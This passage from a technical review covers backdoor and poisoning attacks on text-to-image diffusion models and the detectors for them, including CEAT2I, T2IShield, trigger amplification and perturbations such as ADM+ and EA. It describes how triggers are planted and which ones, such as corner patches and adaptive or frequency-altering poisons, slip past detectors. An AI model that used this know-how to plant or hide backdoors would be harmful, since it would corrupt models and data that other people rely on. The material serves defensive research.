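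The loss also depends heavily on the step number $t$, which training draws at random. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu et al., 2025) computed the loss of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 clean pictures at 21 evenly spaced values of $t$. The loss was highest at $t=0$ and fell to almost nothing at the largest $t$, because training mixes more noise into the latent as $t$ grows. At $t=0$ the latent contains none of the noise $\epsilon$ that the model has to predict, so the model's best guess is zero and the squared error is the square of the noise. At the largest $t$ the latent is practically pure noise, and the model only has to return its input. If a detector records each sample's loss at whatever $t$ came up during training, the samples with the lowest loss will mostly be those that drew a large $t$.

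ABL's poor result is only weak evidence against loss-based detection in general. Gao and colleagues don't mention the loss trap when describing their version, and ABL had poor precision without it even on a classifier. The value of 0.5 was also chosen for classification loss and would need replacing. A fairer test would use the trap, or measure every sample's loss before and after some fine-tuning, at the same few values of $t$ and with the same noise.

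### Comparing the model with its earlier self

Gao and colleagues built their own detector on internal features. It is the first stage of CEAT2I, an attack that lets an infringer fine-tune on a watermarked dataset without the watermark working afterwards. The detector compares the original model, with weights $\theta$, to a copy after 30 of the planned 100 epochs, with weights $\theta_w$. For each image-caption pair, both models receive the same noisy latent $z_t$, the same step number and the same caption vectors. The program records the output of layer $i$ of the U-Net in each model, $f^i$, and computes the squared distance between the two:

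$$D_i = \lVert f^i_{\theta}(z_t,t,c)-f^i_{\theta_w}(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2$$

A large $D_i$ means that 30 epochs of fine-tuning have changed how the model processes this pair. Comparing two models on the same input probably removes much of the variation that makes the loss noisy, because a difficult picture or an unlucky noise draw affects both models. Gao and colleagues plotted the distances at the second-to-last convolutional layer for a set of captioned Pokémon pictures. Marked samples had larger distances than clean ones for all four watermarks they tried.

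The detector uses many layers, and their outputs differ in scale, so it first normalises the distances within each layer. It then lets the layers vote. A layer votes "marked" if the normalised distance is above a threshold $\alpha_1$, and the detector flags the pair if more than $\alpha_2$ layers vote that way:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{D_i>\alpha_1\}>\alpha_2, \qquad \alpha_1=0.4,\quad \alpha_2=15$$

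Here is how the vote might go in an invented case with 20 layers. One simple way to normalise is to rescale each layer's distances so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For the first three layers, the calculation is:

| Layer | Range of distances in the dataset | Marked pair | Clean pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 12 | 9, rescaled to 0.70: vote | 4, rescaled to 0.20: no vote |
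| 2 | 100 to 600 | 350, rescaled to 0.50: vote | 320, rescaled to 0.44: vote |
| 3 | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.025, rescaled to 0.30: no vote | 0.015, rescaled to 0.10: no vote |

Suppose that over all 20 layers the marked pair gets 17 votes and the clean pair gets 4. The detector flags only the marked pair, because only that pair has more than 15 votes. Layer 2 was wrong about the clean pair and layer 3 was wrong about the marked pair, but neither error changed the result.

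This kind of rescaling makes every score relative to the rest of the dataset. Some pair always has the largest distance in a layer, even if nobody has marked anything. The method might therefore flag samples in an entirely clean dataset. The reported tests used marking rates of 10 to 30 percent, so they don't measure how many samples it would flag in that case.

### Finding the trigger by removing words

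Once CEAT2I has a list of suspicious pairs, it looks for the trigger using the model after all 100 epochs. It removes one token at a time from a flagged caption and measures how far the features in the second-to-last convolutional layer move. Removing the trigger should move them much further than removing an ordinary word, because the model should no longer generate the target.

If removing each word in turn from the caption "university a green dragon with wings" gives distances of 9, 1, 2, 3, 1 and 2, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 2.8. CEAT2I treats a word as a candidate if its distance exceeds the mean plus one standard deviation, here about 5.8, so "university" is the only candidate. In another caption, an ordinary word such as "dragon" might also exceed the threshold, so CEAT2I repeats the procedure for every flagged pair and picks the most frequent candidate.

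Gao and colleagues report that this stage identified the trigger with 100 percent accuracy among the detected samples, for all four watermarks on their three datasets. Each of these watermarks uses a single word or character as its trigger. A two-word trigger should still show up, since removing either word would disable it. A trigger in the sentence structure, or in the meaning of the whole sentence, would be harder to locate because the backdoor might still work after any one word is removed. The repeated logo of the Silent Branding Attack has no text trigger for this stage to find.

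### Detection results, and what "accuracy" means in them

The experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and three small public datasets: the Pokémon pictures, a set by the user Ossaili, and pranked03's *flowers-blip-captions*, a set of flower pictures with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. In each test, 20 percent of the pairs carried a watermark. The watermarks were the rebuilt versions of Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, BadT2I-Local and BadT2I-Global. BadT2I-Local puts a small patch in the upper left corner, while the other three target a cartoon cat that fills the whole image.

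CEAT2I's competitors were ABL and T2IShield, a detector that looks for unusual cross-attention maps. The table gives what Gao and colleagues call detection accuracy, in percent, for the Pokémon, Ossaili and flower datasets in that order:

| Watermark | ABL | T2IShield | CEAT2I |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BadT2I-Local | 30.7 / 20.2 / 35.4 | 45.5 / 55.8 / 43.6 | 98.0 / 96.2 / 95.1 |
| BadT2I-Global | 19.5 / 21.0 / 18.5 | 80.5 / 77.8 / 73.8 | 100.0 / 99.0 / 99.2 |
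| Rickrolling | 19.7 / 20.1 / 38.4 | 70.2 / 60.2 / 40.6 | 100.0 / 95.1 / 95.4 |
| VillanDiffusion | 19.4 / 20.5 / 20.0 | 75.3 / 75.2 / 74.6 | 100.0 / 99.1 / 99.2 |

If ABL ran with the stated settings, these numbers can't be accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all verdicts that are right. Out of 1,000 pairs, 200 of them marked, ABL would flag 5 percent, or 50 pairs. If all 50 were clean, ABL would still be right about the other 750 clean pairs, so its accuracy would be 75 percent. If all 50 were marked, its accuracy would be 85 percent. The reported figures for ABL are far lower, from 18.5 to 38.4 percent. They can't be true positive rates either, because 50 flagged pairs can include at most a quarter of the 200 marked ones, and three of the figures are above 25 percent.

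The scores fit precision much better. If ABL picked pairs at random, about 20 percent of its picks would be marked, and nine of its twelve scores lie between 18.5 and 21.0. An F1 score could also fall in the reported range, but random picking would give an F1 of only 8 percent, so the cluster around 20 would be a coincidence. ABL may instead have flagged nearly every pair in this comparison, which would give an ordinary accuracy of about 20 percent but contradict the 5 percent setting.

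The difference matters for CEAT2I's scores. A precision of 95 percent means that about one flagged pair in twenty is clean, but it doesn't measure how many marked pairs the detector missed. In a set of 1,000 pairs with 200 marked, a detector that found 100 of the marked pairs and wrongly flagged 5 clean ones would have about that precision. An infringer who dropped those 105 pairs would be left with 100 marked pairs among 895, a marking rate of about 11 percent. In Gao and colleagues' tests without any countermeasure, the watermark appeared for 82.8 percent of triggered prompts at a marking rate of 10 percent. If the scores are instead ordinary accuracy, the lowest, 95.1 percent, means 49 errors per 1,000 pairs. At worst, all 49 would be missed marks, about a quarter of the 200.

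On either reading, CEAT2I beats the other two by a wide margin. However, the watermarks were not very hard to detect. Three of the four have a full-size target, so about a fifth of the dataset is presumably copies of the same cat picture. A search for duplicate images should find these before training starts, and their captions wouldn't match the picture either. The corner patch is a better test of whether monitoring training helps, because most of the picture still matches its caption. On the patch, CEAT2I scored 95.1 to 98.0 percent, against 43.6 to 55.8 percent for T2IShield.

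The last stage of CEAT2I edits the model to cancel the trigger's effect. On average, the watermark appeared for 92.4 to 98.4 percent of triggered prompts before the attack, depending on the dataset, and for 1.3 to 3.0 percent afterwards. Images from ordinary prompts barely changed. This result doesn't prove that the detector finds most marked samples, because the edit depends on knowing the right trigger, and a modest number of correctly flagged captions could be enough to reveal it.

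### Changing the settings, and an owner who fights back

Gao and colleagues varied the marking rate and the trigger's position in the caption on the Pokémon dataset. They report these results as the share of triggered prompts for which the watermark still appeared, so they test all the stages of CEAT2I together. The averages over the four watermarks are:

| Setting | No attack | After CEAT2I |
|---|---:|---:|
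| 10% marked, trigger first in the caption | 82.8% | 3.0% |
| 20% marked, trigger first in the caption | 92.4% | 3.0% |
| 30% marked, trigger first in the caption | 100.0% | 6.9% |
| 20% marked, trigger in a random position | 86.2% | 2.5% |

Randomizing the trigger's position made little difference to CEAT2I but raised the share of watermarks that survived T2IShield from 14.1 to 47.1 percent. CEAT2I did slightly worse at a 30 percent marking rate, which is a little surprising because more repetition should make the link faster to learn. The removal stage may be the cause, since the watermark was also stronger to begin with. No test used a marking rate below 10 percent, where each epoch repeats the link less often and an early difference might be harder to measure.

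The choice of epoch matters more than the choice of thresholds, since scores changed little over a wide range of thresholds. Detection accuracy on the Pokémon set rose until epoch 30 and then declined, probably because the model has learned little at first and later catches up on the clean samples. An infringer without a list of marked samples can't measure accuracy at each epoch and would have to guess when to stop. Gao and colleagues chose the epoch and both thresholds from tests on the Pokémon set, where they knew which samples were marked. The same settings also worked on the other two datasets, which is some evidence that they carry over, at least to small datasets with the same base model and marking rate.

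Clean data also contain repetition. In Hugging Face's *flowers blip captions*, a similar collection of flower pictures, thirteen listed captions for passion flowers include three that each appear twice, word for word. Repetition on that scale evidently did little harm in the flower tests. A dataset for teaching a model one toy or one person's face is harder, because nearly every clean pair repeats the same link between a name and an appearance, and the model may learn that link as quickly as a watermark.

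Gao and colleagues tested an adaptive adversary, a data owner who designs a trigger against CEAT2I. The owner first trains a model on the clean dataset as a stand-in for the infringer's, then searches for four tokens to add to the captions that minimise the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' features. After 10,000 search steps on the Pokémon set, the trigger produced the watermark 97.8 percent of the time before CEAT2I was applied and 3.4 percent afterwards. Gao and colleagues think the trigger probably failed because the owner had optimised it on a stand-in model and it didn't transfer well to the infringer's.

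This result covers one type of countermeasure on one dataset, and the owner optimised only the words of the trigger. An owner could also vary the target from picture to picture, or use several triggers so that each recurs less often. Any such plan may be difficult because, according to Li and colleagues, a backdoor that is hard to learn takes many more marked samples to implant. A watermark that a model learned as slowly as the clean content might not survive a short fine-tuning run. Slowing the learning somewhat may be possible, however, since one of the attacks they measured slowed the fall in loss on CIFAR-10 and still succeeded 99.1 percent of the time.

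### Perturbations that make pictures harder to learn

Speed-based detectors look for samples that a model finds easy. Many of the invisible perturbations that people use to protect their pictures have the opposite purpose. Styborski and colleagues studied them in textual inversion, a light form of fine-tuning that leaves the whole model unchanged and learns only one new vector, for a made-up word that stands for a particular object. One of their poisons, ADM+, looks for a small change $\delta$ to the picture $x$ that makes the noise as hard as possible to predict:

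$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z'_t,t)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2\right] \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\kappa$$

Here $z'_t$ is the noisy latent of the altered picture, and $\kappa$ is the maximum change allowed to any pixel value. The fine-tuning experiments set $\kappa$ to 16 on a scale of 256.

The 1,000 pictures poisoned with ADM+ had a higher loss than the 1,000 clean pictures only at low to middle values of $t$, roughly below 600 out of 1,000. At $t=0$ the model's best guess is zero whatever the picture shows, and at high $t$ the noise hides the picture, so a perturbation has almost no influence at either end. Averaging the loss over all values of $t$ therefore weakens the signal by including measurements that contain almost no information about the poison.

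This suggests a simple detector that computes each picture's loss at several fixed values of $t$ between about 100 and 600, always with the same noise, and flags pictures whose loss is unusually high. Styborski and colleagues didn't test this. A higher median loss for poisoned pictures doesn't show how well a threshold would separate individual files, since clean pictures also differ in how hard their noise is to predict. The loss filter that Shan and colleagues tried missed more than half of the Nightshade pairs. Choosing $t$ more carefully might work better against poisons like ADM+, but Nightshade isn't designed to raise this loss.

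An attacker could also choose a poison that changes the loss in another way. The six poisons in the study did different amounts of damage on CustomConcept101, a benchmark for teaching models new objects. The table shows how similar pictures generated after textual inversion were to the real object, as measured by an image-comparison network. With clean training pictures, the similarity was 0.46.

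| Poison | How it works | Similarity to the real object |
|---|---|---:|
| ADM+ | Raises the noise-prediction loss | 0.10 |
| SDS+ | Raises the same loss by a different calculation | 0.10 |
| ADM− | Lowers the loss | 0.33 |
| SDS− | Lowers the loss by the SDS calculation | 0.31 |
| DA | Disrupts the model's sampling process | 0.29 |
| EA | Makes the encoder's output resemble another picture's | 0.10 |

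Poisons that lower the loss would evade a detector that flags only high values, but they did much less damage, and a detector could also flag unusually low values. EA is a greater problem because it did as much damage as ADM+ and wasn't designed to change the loss. However, its latents had less high-frequency energy than clean ones, on average over 50 pictures. ADM+ latents had more than clean ones, so a detector for both would have to flag both unusually low and unusually high energy.

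Where the loss falls during training may also help reveal poisoning. During textual inversion on clean pictures, the loss fell mainly in the region that showed the new object. On pictures perturbed with ADM+, SDS+ or EA, it fell by the same proportion inside and outside that region, because the learned word was picking up the perturbation, which covers the whole picture. To use this signal, a trainer would need an outline of the object in each picture, which a segmentation program can draw. The measurements are averages over ten objects with five pictures each, so they show that a poisoned set behaves differently, but not that a trainer could pick out one poisoned picture in a mostly clean set.

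Stopping early doesn't avoid the damage, because the poison already prevented the model from learning the object early in training. On a smaller set of ten objects, the similarity after 1,000 training steps was 0.36 with clean pictures and 0.09 with ADM+. After 10,000 steps, it was 0.44 and 0.10.

Styborski and colleagues used their findings to train on poisoned pictures without first identifying which ones were poisoned. They compressed every picture as a JPEG, which weakens fine perturbations, trained only at $t \geq 500$, and computed the loss only around the object. On CustomConcept101, this raised the average similarity for the six poisons from 0.21 to 0.46, the same as ordinary training on clean pictures.

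## Looking for triggers in the images a trained model generates

A trainer who missed the marks before and during training can still look for them in the images the finished model generates. If the mark is a visible pattern, it may appear in them, possibly more often than in the training images. Pan and colleagues, who stamped patterns on mislabelled photographs, reported this effect in 2023 and called it trigger amplification. Their experiments clearly show the effect, but it is much smaller than their headline numbers suggest.

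### The garbage-truck experiment

They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes such as golf balls, churches and garbage trucks. Every caption read "A photo of a" followed by the class name. They added a trigger only to photographs of things other than garbage trucks, and captioned those photographs as garbage trucks. One trigger was a black-and-white square a tenth of the image's size, and the other was a faint Hello Kitty laid over the photograph. They repeated the experiment on Caltech15, which has 15 classes of 200 pictures each, with binoculars as the target. They also repeated it on CIFAR-10 with deer as the target, using a small diffusion model they trained from scratch.

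After training the model in the ordinary way, they generated 1,000 images from the target prompt and sorted them with two classifiers, one for garbage trucks and one for the trigger. The trigger classifier was 99.5 percent accurate on ImageNette, but it had been trained on stamped examples, so a trainer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't build this classifier.

With the square trigger and a poisoning ratio of 10 percent, the 1,000 images divided as follows:

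| | Trigger present | No trigger |
|---|---:|---:|
| Not a garbage truck | 54.0% | 0.5% |
| Garbage truck | 19.4% | 26.1% |

The trigger therefore appeared in 73.4 percent of the images, and only about a quarter were ordinary garbage trucks. Prompts for the other classes gave pictures of normal quality.

### How large the amplification is

A rise from 10 to 73.4 percent looks like a sevenfold increase. But the 10 percent is a share of the whole dataset, and all the stamped pictures have the same caption. In a set of 1,000 pictures with 100 per class, the attacker stamps 100 pictures and captions them as garbage trucks. They join 100 real trucks, so half the pictures with that caption carry the trigger before training starts. For $K$ equal classes and a poisoning ratio $p$, the share is

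$$p_t=\frac{pK}{pK+1}$$

This gives 50 percent for ten classes and 60 percent for fifteen. The baselines in Pan and colleagues' chart are close to these values, at 49.6 percent for ImageNette, whose classes are not quite equal in size, and 60.0 percent for Caltech15. The real increase on ImageNette is therefore from about 50 to 73 percent, a factor of 1.5. With the Hello Kitty trigger, the increase was smaller, from 49.6 to 59.9 percent.

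Almost all of the increase comes from garbage trucks with the square on them. Stamped pictures of other things made up 49.6 percent of the training pictures with that caption and 54.0 percent of the generated ones, so the model produced them at about the rate at which they appeared in training. In a control experiment with false captions but no trigger, 51.8 percent of the generated images showed the wrong subject. But the training set contained no trucks with the square on them. The model had learned to associate the square with the caption as well as with the mislabelled pictures.

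Guidance seems to cause much of this. The trigger's share of the generated images rose with the guidance scale:

| Guidance scale | Wrong subject, with trigger | Truck, with trigger | Total with trigger |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 49.0% | 5.6% | 54.6% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 13.0% | 65.4% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 19.4% | 73.4% |
| 10 | 55.1% | 22.6% | 77.7% |

In Stable Diffusion's usual convention, a guidance scale of 1 means no exaggeration, and at that scale the total is only five points above the training share. At higher scales, the sampler exaggerates whatever distinguishes the prompt from an empty one, including the square, which appeared only in pictures captioned as garbage trucks. A trainer looking for triggers should therefore generate images with strong guidance. How often the trigger appears also depends on the sampler. On CIFAR-10, where the training share was 50 percent, the trigger appeared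 in 88.4 percent of images with the standard sampler and 63.5 percent with one that Pan and colleagues describe as more random.

### How the faulty images change with the poisoning ratio

At a poisoning ratio of 1 percent, most generated images with a trigger showed the right subject. At 10 percent, most showed the wrong one. In their slides on the study, *Data Poison Diffusion Models*, Pan and Yao sum this up as "More Poison, More Mismatch". A likely reason is that at 1 percent the real trucks outnumber the mislabelled pictures by about ten to one, so the model still learns what a garbage truck looks like. The square is the same in every stamped picture, so it is easy to learn even from a few.

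Pan and colleagues call the change a phase transition and place it at about 5 percent. They tested only four ratios, which is too few to tell a sudden change from a gradual one. The results for the square trigger also differ between datasets:

| Dataset | Poisoning ratio | Training pictures with trigger, target caption | Generated: wrong subject, with trigger | Generated: right subject, with trigger |
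|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNette | 5% | 33.0% | 33.8% | 16.4% |
| ImageNette | 10% | 49.6% | 54.0% | 19.4% |
| Caltech15 | 5% | 42.9% | 52.8% | 37.6% |
| Caltech15 | 10% | 60.0% | 69.6% | 24.4% |

Between 5 and 10 percent, correct subjects with a trigger became rarer on Caltech15 but slightly more common on ImageNette.

Because of this shift, what a trainer should look for depends on the poisoning ratio. At a high ratio, anyone who prompts for a garbage truck and gets a church will suspect something. At a low ratio, the images match their prompts and would probably pass an automatic check for this, so the only clue is the same small pattern appearing repeatedly.

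Correct captions lead to a similar result. When Pan and colleagues added the trigger to pictures of the target class and kept the captions correct, at a poisoning ratio of 5 percent, 82 percent of the generated images had the trigger and none showed the wrong subject. A data owner's watermark works in much the same way, so generated images can also be evidence that somebody used a dataset.

### Running existing detectors on generated images

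Pan and colleagues borrowed three detectors from image classification for cases where the trigger is unknown. All three need a classifier that was trained on the poisoned dataset and so labels any image containing the trigger as a garbage truck.

- Cognitive Distillation searches for the smallest part of a picture that is enough to produce the classifier's output. In a stamped picture the trigger alone is enough, so this part is unusually small.
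- STRIP blends the picture with other pictures and measures how uncertain the classifier becomes. A trigger tends to keep the answer fixed.
- FCT transforms the picture and measures how far the classifier's internal features move. They tend to move further for stamped pictures.

They ran each detector on the training set and then on the same number of generated images. The AUROC was higher on the generated images in all 54 comparisons, which covered three datasets, two triggers and three poisoning ratios. The median gain was about 0.05, but the range was wide:

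| Detector | Dataset, trigger and ratio | AUROC, training set | AUROC, generated images |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cognitive Distillation | Caltech15, Hello Kitty, 1% | 0.551 | 0.803 |
| STRIP | ImageNette, Hello Kitty, 5% | 0.873 | 0.990 |
| STRIP | Caltech15, square, 10% | 0.699 | 0.738 |
| Cognitive Distillation | ImageNette, Hello Kitty, 1% | 0.553 | 0.581 |
| FCT | Caltech15, square, 5% | 0.795 | 0.796 |

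STRIP went from a fair detector to a nearly perfect one on ImageNette. But FCT gained nothing of practical value on Caltech15, and Cognitive Distillation stayed close to chance on ImageNette at 1 percent.

Pan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the greater number of triggers in the generated set, but this can't fully explain it. AUROC compares marked and clean images in pairs, so adding more marked images of the same kind doesn't change it. Extra triggers in the generated set also couldn't have strengthened the response of the classifier behind the detectors, because, according to their description of the method, it was trained on the original training set. Marked and clean images must therefore be easier to tell apart when they are generated. The Cognitive Distillation scores fit this, since the parts it found were smaller in generated images and the marked and clean images were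 further apart. Perhaps the model generates a more uniform version of the trigger, or simpler images around it.

### From a generated image back to the stored files

The trainer still has to find the training samples responsible for a flagged image, because deleting the image does not clean the dataset. One possible method is copy detection, which searches the training set for the picture most similar to the generated image. Pan and colleagues did this with a network called SSCD, which scores the similarity of two pictures by the cosine between their vectors. A score of 0.3 already meant a striking resemblance.

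They used SSCD to study memorisation and did not test whether it could find marked samples. Its usefulness would depend on how closely the model copies. The similarity scores were mostly below 0.3 when they stamped random pictures, but rose well above that when they stamped pictures that had duplicates in the training set. Copy detection would therefore work best on a set with many duplicates, where a search for duplicates might find the suspicious samples anyway.

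This method also risks deleting the wrong files. If a generated image shows a church with a square on it, its closest match may well be a stamped church. If it shows a garbage truck with a square on it, the closest match may be a real, unmarked truck, because the attacker stamped no trucks. At low poisoning ratios, most generated images with the trigger are of this second kind. Using the generated images to learn what the trigger looks like, then searching every stored file for that pattern, might work better. The accuracy of Pan and colleagues' trigger classifier suggests that the search is easy once the trigger is known, at least for a fixed pattern.

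### What a small set of classes leaves open

A trainer can try every prompt when the dataset has ten classes and one caption template. But a web dataset has millions of different captions, and the trigger may appear for only one concept. The trainer would have to generate images for a very large number of prompts, and would already have paid for the training run.

Pan and colleagues tested freer captions on 500 pairs from LAION. They stamped pictures of other things and rewrote the captions to be about a dog. Prompts for a dog then produced the square trigger in 72.2 percent of images and the Hello Kitty trigger in 75.6 percent. This shows that the attack doesn't need a fixed caption, but it is weak evidence for or against amplification. If the ratio was again 10 percent, there were 50 stamped pairs, and with 19 or fewer real dog pictures in the set, more than 72 percent of the training images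 captioned as dogs would already have carried the trigger.

Ordinary prompts don't activate a trigger that was placed in the captions. If the model generates a smiling face only when the prompt contains an invisible character, for example, the trainer could use the stored captions as prompts, since some of them contain that character. Nobody seems to have measured how well this works on a large dataset.

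No later group appears to have directly repeated the amplification measurement. The closest work is the Silent Branding Attack, in which a logo repeated across training pictures reappears in images generated from ordinary prompts. Jang and colleagues tested it with the logo in 25, 50 and 100 percent of the pictures and found that a higher share made the attack more efficient but also easier to detect. Their experiments support checking generated images for repeated patterns, but unlike the garbage-truck study, they do not compare the logo's frequency before and after training.

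### Triggers that survive into synthetic training data

Some developers use diffusion models to make training pictures for other systems, so a trigger that survives into generated images can spread to them. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this on CIFAR-10. They put a trigger on pictures of one class, kept the labels correct and trained a diffusion model on the result. They then trained an image classifier on equal numbers of real pictures and pictures from that model. The backdoor works if the classifier assigns any picture with the trigger to the attacker's class.

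The table compares this with training the classifier directly on real pictures that carry the trigger. The top row gives the percentage of marked pictures in the classifier's training data, and the entries are attack success rates.

| Trigger | 5%, real | 5%, via diffusion model | 2.5%, real | 2.5%, via diffusion model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SIG, a signal across the whole picture | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
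| Narcissus, a pattern fitted to the class | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT, a pattern learned by a network | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |

All three triggers survived well enough to be dangerous, but Narcissus and COMBAT lost a good deal of their strength, probably because the diffusion model reproduces their finer detail less exactly. SIG lost no strength when every picture of the class carried it, and some when only half did. These figures measure how well the triggers survive, not whether the model amplifies them. In the 5 percent test, the attacker had marked the entire class, so the trigger's share could not rise.

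Ordinary quality checks would give the user little warning. The generated pictures had the right labels, and a standard measure of their distance from real pictures hardly changed. The classifiers trained on them scored above 94 percent on normal test pictures, compared with 93.8 percent for one trained on clean real data. However, the Inception Score, which rates how recognisable and varied generated pictures are, rose from 10.0 to 16.0 with SIG. Lu and colleagues describe the score as stable and did not test it as a warning sign.

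It is unclear how far these results extend to newer image generators. The review *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence for this kind of spread comes from diffusion models, and that flow-based generators might pass on triggers differently. Lu and colleagues also found that the triggers were easier to see when they cut sampling to three or five denoising steps than in finished pictures, so a detector that looks only at finished pictures may miss some of the signal.

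## Attention maps during generation, and triggers designed not to disturb them

Some prompt-level detectors judge a prompt by running it through a trained model and recording the cross-attention maps as the image forms. A trigger has to make the model draw something that the rest of the prompt doesn't describe, and this can leave traces in the maps.

To run an attention-map detector over stored captions, a trainer first trains the model on the whole dataset, including any marked samples, so that it learns any backdoor. The trainer then generates an image from every caption, records the attention maps, and removes the pairs whose captions the detector flags. Finally, the trainer starts again from the original model and trains it on the remaining pairs. This requires access to the model's internals, a second training run and a detection threshold suited to the model. It also works only for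 triggers in the captions, so it can't find a recurring logo or a picture altered with Nightshade.

### T2IShield looks for maps that resemble each other

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, described what they believed was the first detector of this kind. It averages each token's map over all 50 denoising steps. If $M_k^{(i)}$ is the map of token $i$ at the $k$-th step, the averaged map is

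$$M^{(i)}=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50}M_k^{(i)}$$

In a clean prompt, each averaged map follows the meaning of its word, so the maps for "dog" and "beach" look different. In a triggered prompt, the maps of the other tokens take on the shape of the trigger's map. Wang and colleagues call this the assimilation phenomenon and explain that the trigger has to suppress the other words for the target to appear. For example, when a Cyrillic "o" makes a prompt about boats on a lake produce a picture of Rick Astley, the picture has no boats or lake for the maps of those words to highlight.

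The simpler of T2IShield's two detectors measures how much the maps differ from each other. For a prompt with $L$ tokens and an average map $\bar M$ across those tokens, it computes

$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M^{(i)}-\bar M\rVert_F$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ squares every entry of a grid, adds up the squares and takes the square root. A low $F$ means the maps are alike, and the detector flags any prompt with $F$ below 2.5.

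Here is an invented example with two tokens and a picture of only four regions:

| Region | Clean prompt, "dog" | Clean prompt, "beach" | Triggered prompt, "dog" | Triggered prompt, "beach" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Upper left | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Upper right | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Lower left | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Lower right | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

In the clean prompt, the average map is 0.3 everywhere, and each token's map differs from it by 0.3 in all four regions. The norm of this difference is $\sqrt{4\times0.3^2}=0.6$ for both tokens, so $F=0.6$. In the triggered prompt, both maps are stronger on the left, and each differs from the average by only 0.1 in each region, so $F$ drops to 0.2. Real maps have many more regions, so their $F$ values are larger.

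Wang and colleagues used 3,000 clean prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts by real users, and 3,000 triggered prompts from Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion to find the threshold. The two groups overlapped considerably, mostly because of VillanDiffusion. Its triggers gave the maps a common shape, but the maps still differed in strength, as in the table's two right-hand columns.

The second detector keeps more detail. It turns each token's map into a list of numbers, compresses the list to 20 values, and computes a covariance matrix, which records how these values vary together from token to token. It then takes the matrix's logarithm and applies linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding the line along which two groups separate best. Training this classifier requires labelled examples of both groups, including prompts from backdoored models.

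For the test, they used another 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts, with new triggers and new targets but the same two attacks:

| Detector | Attack | Precision | True positive rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Threshold on $F$ | Rickrolling | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| Threshold on $F$ | VillanDiffusion | 66.1% | 95.8% | 78.0% |
| Covariance classifier | Rickrolling | 96.6% | 85.8% | 90.8% |
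| Covariance classifier | VillanDiffusion | 80.2% | 95.0% | 86.9% |

The average F1 score was 88.9 percent for the classifier and 86.5 percent for the threshold. However, flagging every prompt would score 66.7 percent on a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts. If each attack's test was balanced this way, the threshold wrongly flagged about 49 percent of the clean prompts on VillanDiffusion, and the classifier about 23 percent. At those rates, a trainer who used the classifier on 1,000 captions, 200 of them marked, would find 190 of the marked captions and wrongly flag about 188 clean ones.

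The classifier's performance also depended on which attacks it was trained on. After training only on VillanDiffusion, it found 67.6 percent of the Rickrolling prompts, compared with 85.8 percent after training on both. The threshold set on VillanDiffusion could be used on Rickrolling with almost no loss, because a single number can't be fitted as closely to one attack.

T2IShield can also search for the trigger inside a flagged prompt. It splits the prompt in half, generates a picture from the first half and compares it with the original picture. If the two are similar enough, it keeps that half. Otherwise it tries the second half. It repeats this process until one token remains. If neither half reproduces the picture, it treats the flag as a false alarm. The search had an F1 score of 86.4 percent on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts. It took about 39 seconds per prompt, so it is better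 suited to checking a short list than to scanning a dataset. Once the trainer knows the trigger word, though, a text search finds every other caption that contains it.

### Why a small target barely changes the maps

The assimilation phenomenon is strongest when the target replaces the whole picture, as in the two attacks that T2IShield used. When the target is only a patch in the corner, the other words in the prompt still determine most of the picture. For the prompt "a dog in a field", the model has to draw the dog and the field, and their attention maps have to stay distinct.

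As a rough calculation, suppose the maps have 16 by 16 regions. BadT2I's corner patch covers a sixteenth of the picture, or 16 of the 256 regions. Even if the trigger made all the maps identical inside the patch, they would differ as before in the other 240. If the differences were spread evenly over the grid, $F$ would fall by only about 3 percent, since $\sqrt{240/256}\approx0.97$. $F$ varies far more than that among clean prompts.

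This fits Gao and colleagues' results on stored training samples, where T2IShield did much worse on the corner patch than on the BadT2I version with a full-size target.

Replacing a single object causes a similar problem. If a trigger turns a dog into a cat, the cat appears where the dog would have been, and the word "field" in the prompt still has its own region. The trigger's map may cover the cat's nose and ears, as Zhai and colleagues observed for BadT2I, without spreading to the rest of the prompt.

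### Dynamic Attention Analysis measures how fast the maps change

Averaging over 50 steps also discards the order in which the maps change. In 2025, the T2IShield group introduced Dynamic Attention Analysis, which examines the individual steps. Wang and colleagues focused on the end-of-text token, which the text encoder adds after the last word and whose vector summarises the whole prompt.

They compared 1,500 clean prompts with 1,500 Rickrolling prompts. During the early steps, the map of the end-of-text token changed faster than the average map of the other tokens in the clean prompts, but more slowly in the triggered ones. They suggest that attention normally moves from the end-of-text token, which summarises the prompt, to the words for particular objects as the picture takes shape, and that a backdoor slows this movement by forcing the model towards a fixed result. They did not test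 this explanation directly, but the end-of-text token does seem to matter, because repeating the measurement with the token at the start of the prompt lowered the average AUROC from 0.862 to 0.669.

The simple version of the detector first measures how much each token's map changes from one step to the next:

$$\Delta_k^{(i)}=\lVert M_{k+1}^{(i)}-M_k^{(i)}\rVert_F$$

It then subtracts the average change of the other tokens from the change of the end-of-text token, and adds up the differences over a few early steps:

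$$S=\sum_k\left(\Delta_k^{(\text{end})}-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i\neq\text{end}}\Delta_k^{(i)}\right)$$

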